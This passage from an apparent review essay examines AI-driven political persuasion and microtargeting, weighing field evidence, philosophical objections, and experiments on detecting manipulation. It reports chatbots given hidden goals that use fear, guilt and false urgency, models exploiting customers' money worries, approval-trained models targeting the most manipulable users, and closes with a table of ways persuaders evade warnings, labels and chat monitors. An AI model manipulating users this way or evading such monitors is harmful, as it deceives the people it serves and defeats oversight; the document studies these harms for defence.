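The referendum example assumed that 5% of voters would talk to the chatbot. If only 1.7% did and everything else stayed the same, the untailored conversations would win about 3,800 votes out of 6.5 million instead of 11,050, and tailoring would add about 190 instead of 560. Even these estimates are generous, since many of the replies may have been a single word asking the bot to stop. Some campaigns also weren't trying to persuade anyone. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes AI texting as a way to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

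All this supports the argument of Simon, an Oxford researcher, that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. His explanation also has the best numerical evidence, because the cost estimates and the response rates lead to the same conclusion.

Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for studies probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly and trust the AI by default. If weak beliefs were the main reason, strongly held ones should hardly change in experiments, but even the people most invested in a conspiracy theory came to believe it somewhat less. Trust in AI can't be the full explanation either, since AI also persuades people who don't know they are talking to a machine.

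Getting a message to voters is a separate obstacle from getting them to read it. Renée DiResta's book *Invisible Rulers* (2024) explains online propaganda through the interplay of influencers, algorithms and crowds. On that view, a well-argued post from an unknown account reaches almost no one unless someone with an audience shares it. Influence operations fit this description. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT, which Tadepalli cites, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. GoLaxy's trouble with fake Facebook accounts was also a distribution problem, since generative AI would not have extended its reach while the platform kept finding the accounts.

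Competing messages probably cancel much of what a campaign achieves, as the corrections did in the conspiracy experiments. In most experiments, participants hear one side for ten minutes and answer the survey straight away, whereas voters hear from the other party the same evening and from friends and the news for weeks. The effects of the British policy conversations faded over a long period, which suggests that some of this loss happens in ordinary life even without an organised opponent. But no field study has measured how much of a campaign's effect is lost this way, and competition explains little about the results of a campaign whose messages 98% of voters ignored.

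AI persuasion may also be happening without anyone noticing. GoLaxy became known only because someone leaked its files. The Zurich accounts argued with people for months on a forum that bans undisclosed bots, and its moderators learned of them only when the researchers told them. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches on its own products, and a careful operator could run an openly available model on private computers. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traced thousands of posts promoting the chipmaker Nvidia to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. Tadepalli doubts that a post from an unknown account changed anyone's mind. That is plausible, but the investigation counted only accounts and posts, not changes of opinion.

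An operation has to reach a great many people to change an election, and the more people it reaches, the more likely someone is to notice, even when detection is poor. Persuasion aimed at a few influential people, such as a legislator's staff, could more easily go undetected. So could persuasion in private chatbot conversations, which don't spread and would score zero on a scale of public reach.

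Linch considers the same conflict and trusts impressions of the real world more than the experiments. Linch rates current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes getting attention and building relationships. This rating is compatible with the experimental results, because a chatbot can win an argument against a champion debater and still be worse than an average canvasser at getting someone to open the door.

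### What absence of evidence can show

Failing to see an effect is strong evidence against it only if observers would probably have noticed it. Suppose, using invented figures, that observers would notice 90% of campaigns that shifted a national vote by five points, but only 2% of those that shifted it by 0.2 points. If they see nothing, the odds of a five-point effect, relative to no effect, fall by 90%, while the odds of a 0.2-point effect fall by only 2%.

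The midterms and the influence reports are therefore good evidence that AI persuasion did not have a large effect nationwide, but they are almost no evidence about small effects. In the referendum example, all the untailored conversations together moved less than 0.2% of the vote, even with 5% of voters taking part. A shift of that size could decide a close race, but nobody could detect it in an election where the polls were off by four points. The effect of tailoring was about a twentieth as large, so election results provide no useful evidence about it.

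Only a field experiment could settle the matter, and it would be expensive because the low response rate requires a very large sample. Suppose a campaign randomly chose which voters a chatbot would text and later surveyed everyone in both groups, including those who never replied to the chatbot. If 1.7% replied and each moved by 8.5 points, the average voter texted would move by 0.14 points. With the 15-point standard deviation used earlier, detecting that effect would require about 170,000 people in each group. Detecting a tailoring effect of 0.43 points among those who replied would require about 66 million in each group.

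A better design would wait until someone replied, then decide at random whether the chatbot could see that person's profile. The 19,000 people per group calculated earlier would then be enough, though getting that many replies would mean texting about 1.1 million voters per group. A national campaign could afford that, and the bots that NPR describes already collect most of the data. But campaigns that hold such data have little reason to publish what they learn from it.

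## Moral arguments for and against targeting people by their beliefs

Targeting may wrong people even if it wins few extra votes and none of its messages are manipulative. The wrong could lie in how the persuader learned about people or in who sees which argument.

Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* that rational persuasion can be wrong even when the persuader states only genuine reasons. The persuader can still lead a person into a mistake, interfere with their autonomy, harm them, treat them as less than an equal, or have no business influencing them. Mitchell and Douglas consider each of these a pro tanto wrong, meaning it makes an act wrong unless something more important justifies it.

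### A method that works for truth and falsehood alike

Zack M. Davis, who devised the vaccination example, pointed out in 2020 that the same arithmetic would work just as well for a soft-drinks company. Let C be a person's inclination to drink Coca-Cola, A the belief that it isn't unhealthy, and B the belief that it tastes good. With the numbers from the vaccination example, the company would raise C more by advertising the taste. But if C = 0.8A + 0.2B, it would raise C more by telling people that the drink isn't unhealthy, whether or not that is true, because 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 is more than 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

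Davis's argument comes to this:

1. The method picks whichever belief the persuader can change to most effect.
2. The calculation is the same whether the persuader's conclusion is true or false.
3. If a method works equally well for truths and falsehoods, its success is no sign that the conclusion is true.
4. So people who change their minds because of it can't take their new conviction as a sign of the truth.

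One reply is that a method can be acceptable even if it also helps liars, as clear writing does. The calculation only chooses the subject, and the persuader still has to convince people about it, which may be easier with the truth. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, the truth had a consistent advantage only when the researchers told the model to be truthful. A persuader who accepts this constraint is therefore using a method that favors the truth. But the constraint isn't a complete answer, because the truthful model still raised belief in conspiracy theories by leaving out context.

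Davis does not object to studying why people believe things. The same procedure can find what Davis calls a crux, a belief that a disagreement depends on. Suppose Tom and a supporter of the police cameras learn that they disagree only about whether cameras reduce burglary. They could look up the figures from similar towns together, and if the figures showed no reduction, the supporter would change sides. A campaigner who had already settled on the conclusion would look up the same figures only to decide whether to show them to Tom.

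Few persuaders can be this open in every conversation. A nurse can't reopen the question of vaccine safety with each parent, and a canvasser can't change the campaign's policy on a doorstep. But Davis's point is mainly that inquiry should come before persuasion. A health authority should find out whether a vaccine is safe before deciding what to recommend, and it can do that before writing to anyone. Mitchell and Douglas add that people with settled views can still present the evidence fairly. A climate scientist can show a sceptic the evidence on both sides, confident that the stronger case will be enough to persuade them.

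### Whether a good cause justifies the method

Vaccination seems to be the strongest example in favor of choosing messages by their effect. Measles is dangerous, vaccination prevents it, and an accurate leaflet about the disease may lead a parent to vaccinate her child. If a health authority is allowed to use the most effective accurate message for a good cause, surely it is also allowed to use a belief network to find that message.

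In *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, which is about public health in general, Brown (2024) gives a reason for doubt. No leaflet can include everything, so someone has to select the facts. A communicator who wants to inform people selects the facts they would find relevant, given their values, while one who wants to persuade them selects the facts that will produce the decision the communicator wants. Brown calls persuasion "sneaky" when it looks like neutral information.

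For example, an advert might say that a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. If 4 in 1,000 patients would otherwise have a heart attack, the drug prevents one heart attack and causes one liver injury per 1,000 patients. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who compares 25 with 0.1 will think the benefit is much greater than the harm.

In the vaccination example, the arithmetic favoured talking about measles because parents are hard to convince about safety. So a mother who wants to know whether the vaccine is safe would get a leaflet about how dangerous measles is. By Brown's standard, the authority has left out what matters to her because the answer is less likely to get her child vaccinated. It could avoid this fairly easily by including the rates of serious side effects from the vaccine and serious complications from measles, side by side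 and in the same units. It could still use the network to help decide which subject comes first.

Brown accepts that an emergency, or serious harm to other people, might justify trying to change behaviour directly. This exception fits vaccination better than advice about diet, because an unvaccinated child can infect a baby too young for the vaccine. But parents who discover that an official leaflet was selective may trust the next one less, and distrust of medicine is one reason people avoid vaccines.

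Sincerity isn't enough to justify the method either, because many anti-vaccine campaigners are sincere. The health authority differs from them in that its claims are true, but a parent can only recognise this if the leaflet gives her enough information to check those claims.

### Consent and privacy

Another objection is that profiling people wrongs them even if the campaign never sends them a message. People have a claim to decide who learns why they hold their beliefs, and a campaign that infers those reasons from their posts, purchases or chats doesn't let them decide.

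Mitchell and Douglas mention a supermarket that worked out from a teenager's data that she was pregnant and sent her coupons for childcare products, which revealed the pregnancy to her family. They also imagine Bertha, who is deciding whether to end a pregnancy and wants to think about it alone before taking advice. A platform infers her situation from her online activity and starts showing her videos by Alice, an influencer she feels she knows. Alice offers good reasons for one of the options. Nobody has lied to Bertha, but Alice is a stranger whose opinion she didn't ask for.

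One reply is that people constantly draw conclusions about each other without permission. A canvasser who sees a child's bicycle in the hall will probably talk about schools. Votes also affect everyone, so citizens may argue with each other about politics uninvited, whereas Bertha's choice is her own. This reply seems right for views that people express in public, but it is weaker when a campaign uses something intimate, such as the flood in Ruth's childhood, to influence a public decision.

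People who agree to hear arguments have not necessarily agreed to be profiled. The users of r/ChangeMyView had invited strangers to change their minds, but nobody asked their permission for a language model to guess their ethnicity and politics from their old posts. The guesses made so little difference that the researchers could hardly justify them by pointing to an important benefit.

Marshall argues in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that even explicit consent has limits. Someone who sits at a booth with a sign saying the moon landing was a hoax, and invites people to change his mind, has agreed to an argument, but he may not have foreseen that a skilled opponent could destroy his whole worldview.

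There is some evidence that persuaders can ask for consent without becoming less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference to its effect. However, those participants had supplied their own reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to learning that someone has profiled them.

### Unequal knowledge

A persuader with a good model of someone's beliefs knows a lot about that person, who knows almost nothing about the persuader. Marshall's main argument helps explain why this might be a moral problem. Marshall assumes that people keep many of their political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as staying close to friends, and also see those beliefs as proof of their good judgement.

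Suppose a campaigner learns that Anna opposes the cameras partly because all her friends do. The campaigner can respond in three ways:

- **Ignore it.** The campaigner argues only about how long the police keep footage. If Anna changes her mind, she may fall out with her friends, and the campaigner has shown no concern for that. Marshall calls this insensitive.
- **Say it.** The campaigner tells Anna that she only opposes the cameras to fit in. This insults her, and Marshall calls it uncivil.
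- **Use it without saying so.** The campaigner sends a volunteer who resembles Anna's friends, to make changing sides feel safe. Marshall compares this to pulling a puppet's strings and calls it manipulative.

Marshall concludes that persuasion of this kind is always prima facie disrespectful, meaning disrespectful unless something about the case removes or outweighs the objection. Good consequences can outweigh the objection, but the persuader may still owe an apology. A campaigner who knows nothing about Anna's friends can't exploit them, so a belief model that supplies information about them makes manipulation easier.

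Marshall applies the argument to deep canvassing, as practised in studies by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. In conversations of about ten minutes, canvassers listened without judging and exchanged stories with voters. This reduced prejudice against transgender people and undocumented immigrants, and the effect lasted for months. The canvassers used stories partly because earlier research suggested that people argue back less against a story than against an argument. Marshall thinks the violence these groups face may well justify the technique, but still finds it prima facie manipulative. Marshall objects that the canvassers seem open-minded although they have already decided what conclusion the conversation should reach, and that they don't mention their training.

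This standard may be too strict. Listening without judging is ordinary politeness, and most voters know that a canvasser wants to persuade them. Marshall's assumption about personal reasons may also hold too rarely to support the argument. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, even the people most invested in a theory responded to evidence, though less than others did.

The problem with targeting seems to be that only the campaign can use what it knows about the other person. Unequal knowledge can't be wrong in itself, because patients want their doctors to know things that they don't. Mitchell and Douglas quote the philosopher Sarah Buss, who says that a manipulator treats the other person as "a character in his plot". A campaign could reduce this problem by showing Anna her profile, letting her correct it, and answering her questions about its motives.

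Marshall gives an example of a more equal conversation. The blues musician Daryl Davis approached a Ku Klux Klan leader, Roger Kelly, because he wanted to understand Kelly's racist views. They talked for years, and Kelly eventually left the Klan. A chatbot instructed to win Anna's support could imitate Davis's curiosity, but nothing she told it would change its goal.

### Claims that only receptive people see

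Mitchell (2024) argues in *A Too Intimate Internet* that a candidate can mislead voters using only honest arguments. In Mitchell's example, an imaginary politician named Peter has sound, evidence-based arguments for all his policies. He uses personal data to show each voter only the arguments likely to persuade that voter.

1. Voters reasonably assume that a candidate has told them his main reasons for seeking their vote.
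2. Peter hides the reasons that might put them off.
3. So each voter gets a false impression of what Peter stands for, although everything he says is true.

The first premise draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that listeners expect speakers to include whatever information the purpose of a conversation requires. If a driver asks the way to the station and a passer-by sends her down a road without mentioning that cars can't reach the station that way, he has misled her without saying anything false.

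Peter could object that he has to be brief. Mitchell replies that Peter saves nobody any time, because an online campaign shows its messages repeatedly and he could use the repeats to present his other arguments. Another philosopher, Claudia Mills, defends a politician who talks about jobs in a town hit by recession and mentions his support for gay rights to a different audience. No speech can cover everything, so in her view he may concentrate on what his listeners care about most. Mitchell and Douglas answer that the townspeople may care just as much about gay rights, and that the politician avoids the subject because it would lose him votes.

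A better defence of Peter is that few people expect an advert to be complete. As Brown notes, customers expect a used-car dealer to play down a car's faults. This weakens the case against any single advert. But a voter who knows that Peter has left something out still doesn't know what, and her neighbours may not be able to tell her, because they have seen only the parts chosen for them.

Targeting can also protect a claim from criticism. Peter avoids people he can't persuade, partly because they might start preparing objections. Suppose a campaign writes a leaflet about flood gates in a town of 50,000, where 1 in 1,000 residents knows enough to notice a mistake in it. If everyone gets the leaflet, about 50 people could notice. If 2,000 people chosen at random get it, about two could. If the campaign sends it only to 2,000 people who seem likely to believe it, perhaps nobody would notice,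 because experts would be among the first people it avoids.

*Dark Advertising and the Democratic Process* quotes a 2018 report by the journalist Julia Carrie Wong, who wrote that a candidate could use Facebook to promise one thing to one group and the opposite to another, in adverts hidden from the general public. In *Microtargeting, Dogwhistles, and Deliberative Democracy*, Howdle objects to microtargeting whatever the adverts contain, because a vote makes its result legitimate only if adequate public deliberation comes first, and microtargeting threatens that deliberation. Attila Mráz's account of campaign ethics goes further and implies a ban on targeted political advertising online.

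Defenders of targeting can point out that politicians have always spoken to separate audiences, in union halls and specialist magazines, and that a ban would stop a party from writing to tenants about rent. But a journalist could attend the union meeting or buy the magazine, so the objection to targeting is strongest when outsiders can't see the messages. Publishing every advert would help critics find false or contradictory claims, though they would still need a way to reach the people who saw the adverts. Private chatbot conversations are a harder case, because each one is different and has only one reader.

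In *How Propaganda Works* (2015), the philosopher Jason Stanley argues that propaganda can be true and sincere. He is especially concerned with contributions to public debate that appear to serve an ideal while tending to undermine it. A campaign that invited everyone to join an open debate, but made sure that no two groups heard the same case, would fit this description even if it never lied. It is less clear whether ordinary microtargeting fits, because that depends on whether it erodes public debate. This is partly a question of fact, but measuring how many people an advert persuades can't answer it.

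### The case for adapting to the listener

One argument for targeting people by their beliefs is that reasons help people only if they can understand them and see why they matter. Since people differ in what they know and care about, the argument goes, a persuader who respects them will often have to say different things to different people. Much of what people admire in good communicators is this kind of tailoring. A teacher who notices that a pupil has misunderstood fractions explains them differently to that pupil. Brown describes it as current best practice for doctors to work out with each patient which treatment best serves the patient's values, which requires learning what those values are.

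Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, argues that trying to persuade people on moral matters is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. If so, leaving people out of a debate can also be disrespectful, and untailored messages often leave out minorities. Suppose 900 voters in a town care mostly about water bills and 100 live on a street that floods. A leaflet with room for one subject will probably be about bills, and those 100 will learn nothing about flood gates. In 2006, the US Republican National Committee aimed messages at working-class snowmobilers, whose concerns would hardly have appeared in a national advert.

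These examples support adapting a message, but not for every reason. The teacher chooses an explanation because it will help the pupil understand, and she will answer if the pupil asks about something she left out. Peter leaves something out because the voter might object to it.

Lawyers are a closer comparison, because they also want to win and tailor their arguments to the judge. But the opposing lawyer hears those arguments and can reply. The comparison therefore supports fitting a campaign's arguments to its listeners, but not hiding them from its opponents. A campaign could start its leaflet for the flooded street with the gates and tell readers where to find the rest of its case, including what the buyout would cost.

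### When giving reasons is disrespectful

Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that offering someone reasons, even good ones, can be paternalistic. This happens when the persuader distrusts the other person's ability to weigh the reasons that bear on her own good, conveys this distrust, and intrudes on a decision that is hers to make. If Alice were an acquaintance who pressed her arguments on Bertha the day Bertha learned she was pregnant, she might do all three. Mitchell and Douglas think that arguing with Bertha after she has decided can be even worse, because it implies that she chose badly and may leave her doubting her own judgement.

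Other philosophers disagree about whether this is wrong and, if so, why. *Paternalistic persuasion*, an article about doctors and patients, defends the common view that offering arguments without manipulation isn't paternalistic. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees with Tsai that rational persuasion can be disrespectful, but says it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. This account has a practical advantage, because Alice could ask whether Bertha wants to hear her view.

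Tsai's argument applies better to messages about health or money than to election campaigns, because campaigns usually want votes for their own purposes rather than to protect voters from bad choices. But profiling could make the intrusion worse, because software that detects indecision can deliver arguments just when someone wants time to think.

Secret targeting also creates a difficulty for Tsai. If Bertha never learns that anyone singled her out, the messages may convey no distrust, so secrecy would seem to make them less disrespectful. Most people would probably say it makes them more disrespectful. The insult can therefore be only part of what is wrong with targeting her.

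### Using a belief's history as an argument

Someone who knows where a belief came from can also use its history openly, as an argument against the belief. Suppose a campaigner for the company tells another resident, Sam, that he distrusts it only because his parents did:

1. Sam distrusts the company because of his upbringing.
2. His upbringing has no bearing on how well the company looks after the flood gates.
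3. So Sam has no good reason to distrust it.

This doesn't follow, because Sam may have found good evidence since. But the origins of a belief can sometimes be a reason to doubt it. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. Cohen later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept the distinction between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on facts. Harvard graduates tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He suspected that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

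Influences like this can't always make a belief irrational, because then hardly any beliefs would be rational. But a man who learns that a hypnotist made him believe Portland is the capital of Maine can't reasonably go on believing it. Vavova proposes that people should become less confident to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. To judge this independently, they have to set aside the belief in question and their arguments for it. Otherwise, Cohen could reassure himself that Oxford must have taught him well because it had taught him the right answer.

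In one of Vavova's examples, a woman watches a video and then reads data that convince her that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The researchers later tell her that half of the participants saw a version of the video with hidden cues to interpret the data this way. She can't tell which version she saw, so she should be less confident in her conclusion. The chance that she saw the cues may be higher than one half, because all the participants who saw them reached her conclusion. If half of the others did too, two out of every three people who share her view saw the cues.

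Roger White, another philosopher, thinks worries like Cohen's are really about disagreement. He says Cohen should worry because other intelligent people with the same evidence reached a different conclusion. Vavova replies that disagreement isn't necessary for such a worry. If a dictator brainwashed everyone into the same beliefs, learning about it would still give them a reason to doubt those beliefs.

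White also warns that requiring people to prove their own reliability without relying on anything in doubt would lead to scepticism about almost everything. Vavova's principle avoids this by requiring a specific reason to suspect a mistake. Cohen has such a reason, because he considered the two universities equally good and at least one group of graduates must be wrong. He would have less to worry about if he had independent evidence that Harvard's students were more easily swayed by a charismatic teacher.

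Applied to distrust of the water company, the principle gives different results for different histories:

| What a resident learns about the origin of the distrust | What the resident should do |
|---|---|
| It began when one of the company's gates failed and flooded the resident's home | Treat the flood as evidence, but check whether it is out of date |
| It came from the resident's parents, and nothing suggests that they were unreliable about the company | Keep the belief |
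| It came from the resident's parents, whose employer paid them to spread complaints about the company | Be less confident and check the company's record |
| Half the town received forged inspection reports, and the resident may have read one | Be much less confident until it is clear which reports were forged |

Upbringing alone therefore doesn't undermine Sam's belief. The campaigner would also have to show that Sam's upbringing was likely to have misled him. That requires knowing Sam's history, which the campaigner can't learn from surveys of his current beliefs. Marshall would add that the remark is uncivil even if it is true, because it tells Sam that he didn't think for himself. A close friend might be able to say it, especially one who had accepted similar criticism from Sam, but a campaign has no such relationship with him.

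The campaigner would also have to apply the argument to both sides. If people in the town mostly inherit their parents' opinion of the company, regardless of its record, those who trust it have as much reason as Sam to doubt their opinion. A campaigner who mentions upbringing only to opponents is choosing the argument for its effect, as the soft-drinks company did when it chose between taste and health.

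## Experiments on detecting manipulation and warning its targets

Sam could have discounted the remark about his upbringing if he had known that the campaigner made it only to opponents. Researchers have tested several ways to give people this kind of knowledge, including warnings, labels, short exercises and software that monitors a chatbot's replies. Most of these depend on recognising manipulation reliably.

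### How often a chatbot manipulates

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested whether more manipulation makes a chatbot more persuasive. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people for Google DeepMind. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, a definition that draws on several of the philosophical accounts. They measured it by looking for eight techniques: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

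The participants lived in the US (3,749), the UK (3,590) and India (2,762), and each considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative techniques and the other only to pursue its goal, without deceiving anyone or making things up. Afterwards, participants could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

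A language model then checked the policy conversations for the eight techniques. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the version given only a hidden goal.

The manipulative version usually didn't influence people more than the other version did. On public policy, both versions changed people's views more often than the cards did, with no clear difference between the two. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening a view that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing one or getting people to stake their bonus. Health was the only topic on which it made more people switch sides than the other version did. Results in India differed from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons, so results from one country may not hold in another.

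Some of the techniques may even make the model less persuasive. People shifted less in the direction the model wanted in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. But the researchers didn't assign individual techniques at random, and a model may appeal to guilt mainly when people are already resisting.

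A count of manipulative techniques is therefore useful for judging how a model treats people, but not for predicting how many of them it will persuade. For the same reason, a safeguard could remove these techniques and leave most of the model's influence intact.

### Recognising exploitation in a reply

A model could use the eight techniques on anybody. Exploiting what a particular person has revealed is closer to what the campaigner did with Ruth's flood. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested for such exploitation in 15 language models playing customer-service assistants. They first asked each model which of two options it would recommend in each of 540 everyday situations, then told it to promote the option it had not chosen.

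In one situation, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason. This procedure is close to the comparison Klenk proposed.

Each message also had a twin in which the customer said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Let *e* be the share of replies that use the customer's situation as a reason, or as pressure, to accept the promoted option. The targeting effect is then

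(*e* with the goal − *e* without it, for vulnerable customers) − (*e* with the goal − *e* without it, for their twins)

As an invented example, suppose the goal raises *e* from 2% to 20% for customers short of money and from 2% to 9% for their twins. The targeting effect is then 18 − 7 = 11 percentage points. In the nine openly available models, the measured effect was 10.4 points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for anxious ones. Customers who knew little about the subject were slightly less likely than their twins to get such a reply, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. Of all 15 models, 12 exploited anxiety or money worries.

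Jiang and colleagues then trained software to distinguish exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk. It was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message, compared with 50% for guessing. Language models without special training were right at most 62% of the time. The trained detectors missed more exploitation when the customer was vulnerable, possibly because kind replies to anxious people also mention the anxiety. They also did worse on a type of vulnerability that was missing from their training.

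Identifying who was responsible for a sales push was harder. When the business had told the model to hide its goal, detectors trained on open selling could barely tell whether the push came from the business or from the model's default behavior. They scored 53 for the commercial models, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data raised the score to 84.

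The same test would be difficult to use on a political campaign. Its definition of manipulation covers any use of the person's situation as a reason for the promoted option, so it could flag a campaign that openly told Ruth it was sending repair figures because of her flood, a message that most accounts would not count as manipulation. The airline case also has a benchmark in the model's own recommendation, but the two sides in a referendum would not agree on one.

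### Warnings and labels

A simpler approach is to warn people that a message matches their profile. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested this on people who scored high or low on the personality trait of openness to experience. Each person rated the text of 15 political ads from Facebook, ten of which matched their level of openness. Five of the matched ads came with a popup, which in the later studies warned that the ad "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

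| Study | People | Advantage of matched ads (points out of 5) | Reduction from the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 |

Only the reduction in the last study was statistically significant, and Carrella and colleagues consider all three practically equal to zero. But they used a generous threshold, treating any effect smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, which is 85% of the advantage of matched ads in study 2a. On average, the warning removed a little under a quarter of the advantage, a weak effect but perhaps not zero.

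The ratings measured how persuasive the ads seemed, not whether anyone changed their mind. Some participants may have taken the popup as confirmation that the ad suited them. Participants also knew the researchers had worked out their personality from survey answers they had given willingly. People object more to covert tracking, so a warning about that might have had a larger effect.

Labeling messages as AI-written doesn't seem to make them less persuasive either. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some of them that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.74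 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although nearly 95% of those who saw the label believed it.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that such a label wouldn't remove more than about a fifth of the effect. This fits the result of a similar disclosure in the conspiracy experiments. But the messages weren't tailored, and a label about authorship doesn't reveal what the sender knows. If Ruth learned that a machine had written the leaflet about the flood gates, she still wouldn't know why she had received it.

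### Exercises that reveal the targeted trait

People might resist targeting better if they could spot it themselves. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) showed British women aged 18 to 40 ten beauty ads from the Facebook trial by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues. Half of the ads were written for extraverts and half for introverts, and the women had to say which ones were aimed at their own personality.

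Before seeing the ads, half of the 284 women in the first experiment filled in a short questionnaire on extraversion and learned how they compared with other people. They classified 90% of the ads correctly, compared with 64% for the other half, who had answered questions about their use of technology. In a second experiment with 544 women, the extraversion questionnaire raised accuracy to 83% even without feedback. Reading a description of extraversion didn't help, which suggests that people need to think about how extraverted they are.

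The women also became better at recognising ads that were not aimed at them, so the exercise didn't simply make them more suspicious. But they knew they were looking for targeting by personality, and people scrolling through a news feed normally aren't looking for it. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also didn't test whether the women who spotted the targeting were harder to persuade.

### Assistants that monitor the conversation

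*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a cartoon dog that monitors a chat as it happens and barks when it detects manipulation. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot used a manipulative technique in 10 of its 28 replies. For instance, it flattered participants or praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative.

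| Protection | Steered choices that followed the chatbot |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat that required a written answer | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. Of the people who got it, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with half of the unprotected group. With 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rank the four kinds of protection reliably, so the briefings may have worked too.

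Participants could also flag replies they found manipulative, but 80% never did, and the successful warning didn't clearly increase flagging. People apparently followed the chatbot less without becoming better at identifying its techniques. The women in the extraversion experiments did become better at identifying targeting, but those experiments didn't measure persuasion, so we can't tell whether this protected them.

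The largest effect comes from an interface that explains each technique and reveals the chatbot's hidden aim. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about. The chatbot secretly pursued a harmful goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After its third reply, about half the participants got a warning and a short tutorial. From then on, they saw tags on manipulative replies and could click on a reply to highlight the relevant words and see the aim behind them.

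People's beliefs moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's goal with the interface, 78% less than the 15.3 points they moved without it. Trust in the chatbot's good intentions was 3.51 on a seven-point scale with the interface and 5.02 without it. The interface had a smaller effect on whether people planned to act on the advice, and about 40% of their messages still showed no resistance.

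This is a much stronger result than that of the popup on the Facebook ads. One likely reason is that the interface reveals the adviser's harmful aim, which gives people a reason to reject the advice, whereas learning that an ad suits one's personality is no reason to think its claims are wrong. Some participants may also have understated how far their beliefs had moved to avoid admitting that the chatbot had fooled them.

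The main problem is that the interface took its tags from the chatbot's own plan, which recorded the technique and aim of each reply, instead of detecting manipulation itself. A real manipulator would not provide this plan. Smith and colleagues also tried a language model as a detector, but its agreement with two human judges was close to chance, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other. Jiang's detectors did better at a narrower task, in which the type of exploitation was specified in advance and thousands of training examples were available. The 78% therefore measures the effect of accurate disclosure, and warnings based on current detectors would probably achieve less.

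### Training models not to manipulate

Two OpenAI models in the customer-service test suggest that a safeguard inside the model could stop a manipulative message before anyone reads it. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the business's option in at most 2.1% of its replies. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it in 31.3% of its replies when it had an open sales goal, but it was less likely to use customers' money worries against them than to use their twins' lack of such worries. It advised one customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

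Newer models aren't always safer. The newest Gemini model in the test had a targeting effect of about 20 points for both anxiety and money worries. The test also doesn't show which part of training made the two OpenAI models behave differently.

According to Bengio and colleagues, training against manipulation has had mixed success and can reward subtler deception. Training for other purposes can also make the problem worse. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Williams and colleagues in which models that learned from users' approval began to target the users who were easiest to manipulate.

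### How persuaders could adapt

These measures all work after profiling, at steps where persuaders have ways around them. A tool that warns people about personality targeting even needs to know their personality, so they would have to give it the same information that the campaign wants.

| Measure | Step it interrupts | How a persuader could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about microtargeting | Reception | Match people on something the software doesn't check |
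| AI label | Reception | Leave it off, or have a person rewrite the text |
| Personality exercise | Reception | Target a different trait |
| Monitor in a chat | Reception | Replace obvious techniques with one-sided facts |
| Safer training | Choice of message | Use a different model |

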